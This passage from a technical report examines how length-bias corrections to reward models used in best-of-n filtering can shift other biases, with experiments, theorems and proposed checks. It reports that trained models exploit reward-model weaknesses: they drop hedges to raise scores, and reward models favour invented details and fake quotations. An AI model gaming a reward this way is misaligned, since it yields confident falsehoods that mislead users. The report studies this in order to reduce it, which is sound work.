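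On GSM8K the error went the other way, and all five models ended up scoring longer solutions to the same problem higher. Harder problems may get both longer solutions and lower scores, in which case a pooled correction would raise the scores of longer solutions.

The practical damage was modest. On AlpacaEval, calibrated selections had length-controlled win rates of 48.2% to 51.2% against the original selections. Nulling did better for four of the five models, at 51.5% to 54.4%, but worse for AllenAI's, at 46.2%. The comparison somewhat favours nulling, because its AlpacaEval probes came from long and short responses to the same prompt, while calibration ran at its default strength on pooled data. The win rate also still depends partly on length. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case in which one model's rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed.

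ArmoRM's verbosity correction has the same weakness as calibration, because it also removes a correlation across pooled data. The re-test didn't include ArmoRM. ArmoRM's RM-Bench results suggest that the correction may help with best-of-n selection, but the design doesn't guarantee that the penalty will have the right size, or even the right direction.

A developer can check this on the candidate pool by calculating the correlation between length and score separately for each prompt, then averaging the correlations. If the correction has gone too far, the developer can use the 19 published ratings to refit the penalties after subtracting each prompt's average rating and average verbosity.

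### Reward bias substitution

Correcting one bias can make another worse, even when the correction removes the bias it targets. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against Skywork's Llama-based V2 reward model, deducting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times, for 600 steps per run.

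| Measure | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

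The model trained without a penalty stayed at the untrained model's level on every accuracy and confidence measure, so the penalty caused the changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a model benefits from dropping hedges because this saves tokens and raises the reward model's score.

That explanation fits the rise in confidence better than the fall in accuracy. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of the increase came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. The researchers didn't directly measure whether the model had learned to exploit the reward for confidence or whether it refused more questions. The four runs at the highest penalty also varied a lot, with a 95% interval for accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. The lower penalty's effects on accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

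The reward model has other exploitable weaknesses. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same Skywork model that examined 17 attributes of responses. The reward model scored 10 of them higher, while a strong judge model scored them lower. Those 10 included invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words.

### Why a fixed test set cannot certify a correction

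Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark test can certify a correction to a reward model, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response in the test set. Such tests, including RewardBench, are the usual way to check a corrected model. The same results could come from a correction that works, one that improves quality but shifts another bias, one that shifts another bias and lowers quality, or one that only lowers quality.

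Their proof uses a score that adds up length, confidence and quality, and a correction that removes length. The three traits are uncorrelated in the test set. A model then trains by reinforcement learning with a drift penalty $\beta$, once on the original score and once on the corrected one. With all traits on a common scale, the correction changes the trained model's average quality and confidence by

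$$\Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, quality}}}{\beta}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho_{\text{length, confidence}}}{\beta},$$

where the correlations $\rho$ are those in the starting model's own responses. If that model's longer answers tend to be worse, removing the reward for length improves quality. If they tend to be better, the same correction does harm. A test set from another source gives no information about these correlations.

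A second theorem shows that it is sufficient to compare responses from models trained with the original and the corrected score, and to measure the change in true quality and in every other unwanted trait. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend best-of-n selection or a short training run from at least two different starting models, with a report on length, confidence and sycophancy. Such a test can rule out substitution only among the traits it measures. None of the 30 published works they surveyed includes all the evidence needed.

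### From reinforcement learning to a single pass

A distillation filter avoids part of this problem. The theorem assumes that the test responses come from a different source than the model being optimised, but a developer who filters has the teacher's own candidates. The developer can get the required before-and-after evidence by comparing the responses selected using the original score with those selected using the corrected score, as long as someone can judge their quality.

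Substitution can still happen in one pass. The table shows how far best-of-5 moves the average kept response, in standard deviations, for three invented teachers. For each teacher, one pair of traits has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, and the other pairs are uncorrelated. The values were calculated by applying the best-of-n formula to the score from the proof.

| Teacher's longer answers are | Quality: original score | Quality: corrected | Confidence: original score | Confidence: corrected |
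|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Better | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| More hedged | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.82 |

The correction doubles the quality gain for the first teacher and slightly reduces it for the second. For the third, quality stays the same but the shift towards confident answers doubles, because the original score's bias towards length had kept hedged answers from being filtered out.

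The size of the effect in reinforcement learning is a poor guide to its size in a filter. Over 600 steps, the model could learn to write answers that were rare or absent in its earlier output, whereas best-of-5 can only choose among the teacher's existing responses. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues on ten reward models, where accuracy on RewardBench predicted the outcome better for best-of-n (a rank correlation of 0.75) than for reinforcement learning (0.61). Accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points in the best-of-64 re-test, compared with 15 on TriviaQA, but the tasks and corrections differ, and the re-test didn't measure confidence.

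### Changing the selection rule

A developer can also reduce the influence of every bias by selecting less strictly, for example by dropping the lowest-scoring of five responses and choosing at random from the other four. Under the normal model, this shifts the average of each trait a quarter as much as best-of-5 does, so a score that correlates 0.3 with length would lengthen the kept responses by 0.09 standard deviations instead of 0.35. No kind of response can become more than 1.25 times as common, so a flaw in 2% of the teacher's responses could reach at most 2.5% of the kept ones, compared with at most 9.6% under best-of-5.

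The gain in quality should also shrink to a quarter, but the fine-tuning experiments by Xu and colleagues and by Li and colleagues suggest it would shrink less, since most of the benefit seemed to come from avoiding low-scoring responses. Neither team trained students on four responses out of five, so the exact rule is an extrapolation.

Matching candidates for length targets length bias more directly. The filter could discard responses whose length is far from the median for their prompt, then choose the highest-scoring of the rest. This avoids the pooling problem because it only compares responses to the same prompt, but it requires more samples and can remove the only complete answer to a question with many parts.

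Experiments on reward-model training give mixed, indirect evidence about separating length from quality. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen and colleagues gave a reward model separate outputs for length and quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, this nearly eliminated the correlation between the quality output and length, largely preserved accuracy, and improved the trained models at equal length. A similar design reduced accuracy in a later comparison by Bu and colleagues. Even when responses are matched for length, the filter can still select for confidence or layout.

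Combining several reward models helps to the extent that their errors differ. Suppose two scores each correlate 0.5 with quality, and a developer puts them on the same scale and averages them. If their errors are independent, the average correlates 0.63 with quality, and best-of-5 selection raises quality by 0.74 standard deviations, compared with 0.58 using either score alone. If their errors correlate 0.8, the gain is only 0.60. This is a reason to avoid pairing closely related models such as ArmoRM and FsfairX.

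Reward models with different ancestry can still share errors. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored hedged answers too low, so averaging them would preserve that bias. The broader evidence on ensembles comes mainly from work that optimises a model against them. In that setting, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it (*Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but do not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, 2024).

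Where answers can be checked reliably, a verifier removes far more errors than any of these changes. In the best-of-64 test on GSM8K, even the most accurate reward model selected a wrong answer to 28% of the questions, although for some questions none of the 64 answers may have been right. A developer should run the verifier on all the candidates before scoring them, because verifying only the top-scoring response would discard prompts where that response was wrong but another was correct. The reward model, or the likelihood rule that Tiwari and colleagues tested, can then choose among the responses that pass.

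For open-ended prompts, people have to supply the outside evidence. Reviewers can compare a kept and a discarded response to the same prompt without knowing which is which. About 400 such pairs are enough to estimate how often the filter kept the better response to within 5 percentage points. Reviewers can also read discarded responses to learn what kinds of good answer the filter removes. A random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 2% of the discards.

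The best evidence that such checks are worth their cost comes from Skywork's training of reward models, where human filtering helped far more than filtering by language models alone, especially when annotators had search tools. Search tools matter because people share some of the reward model's biases. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues in which readers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text. A reviewer who judges by impression alone may therefore approve the same confidently worded mistakes as the reward model.
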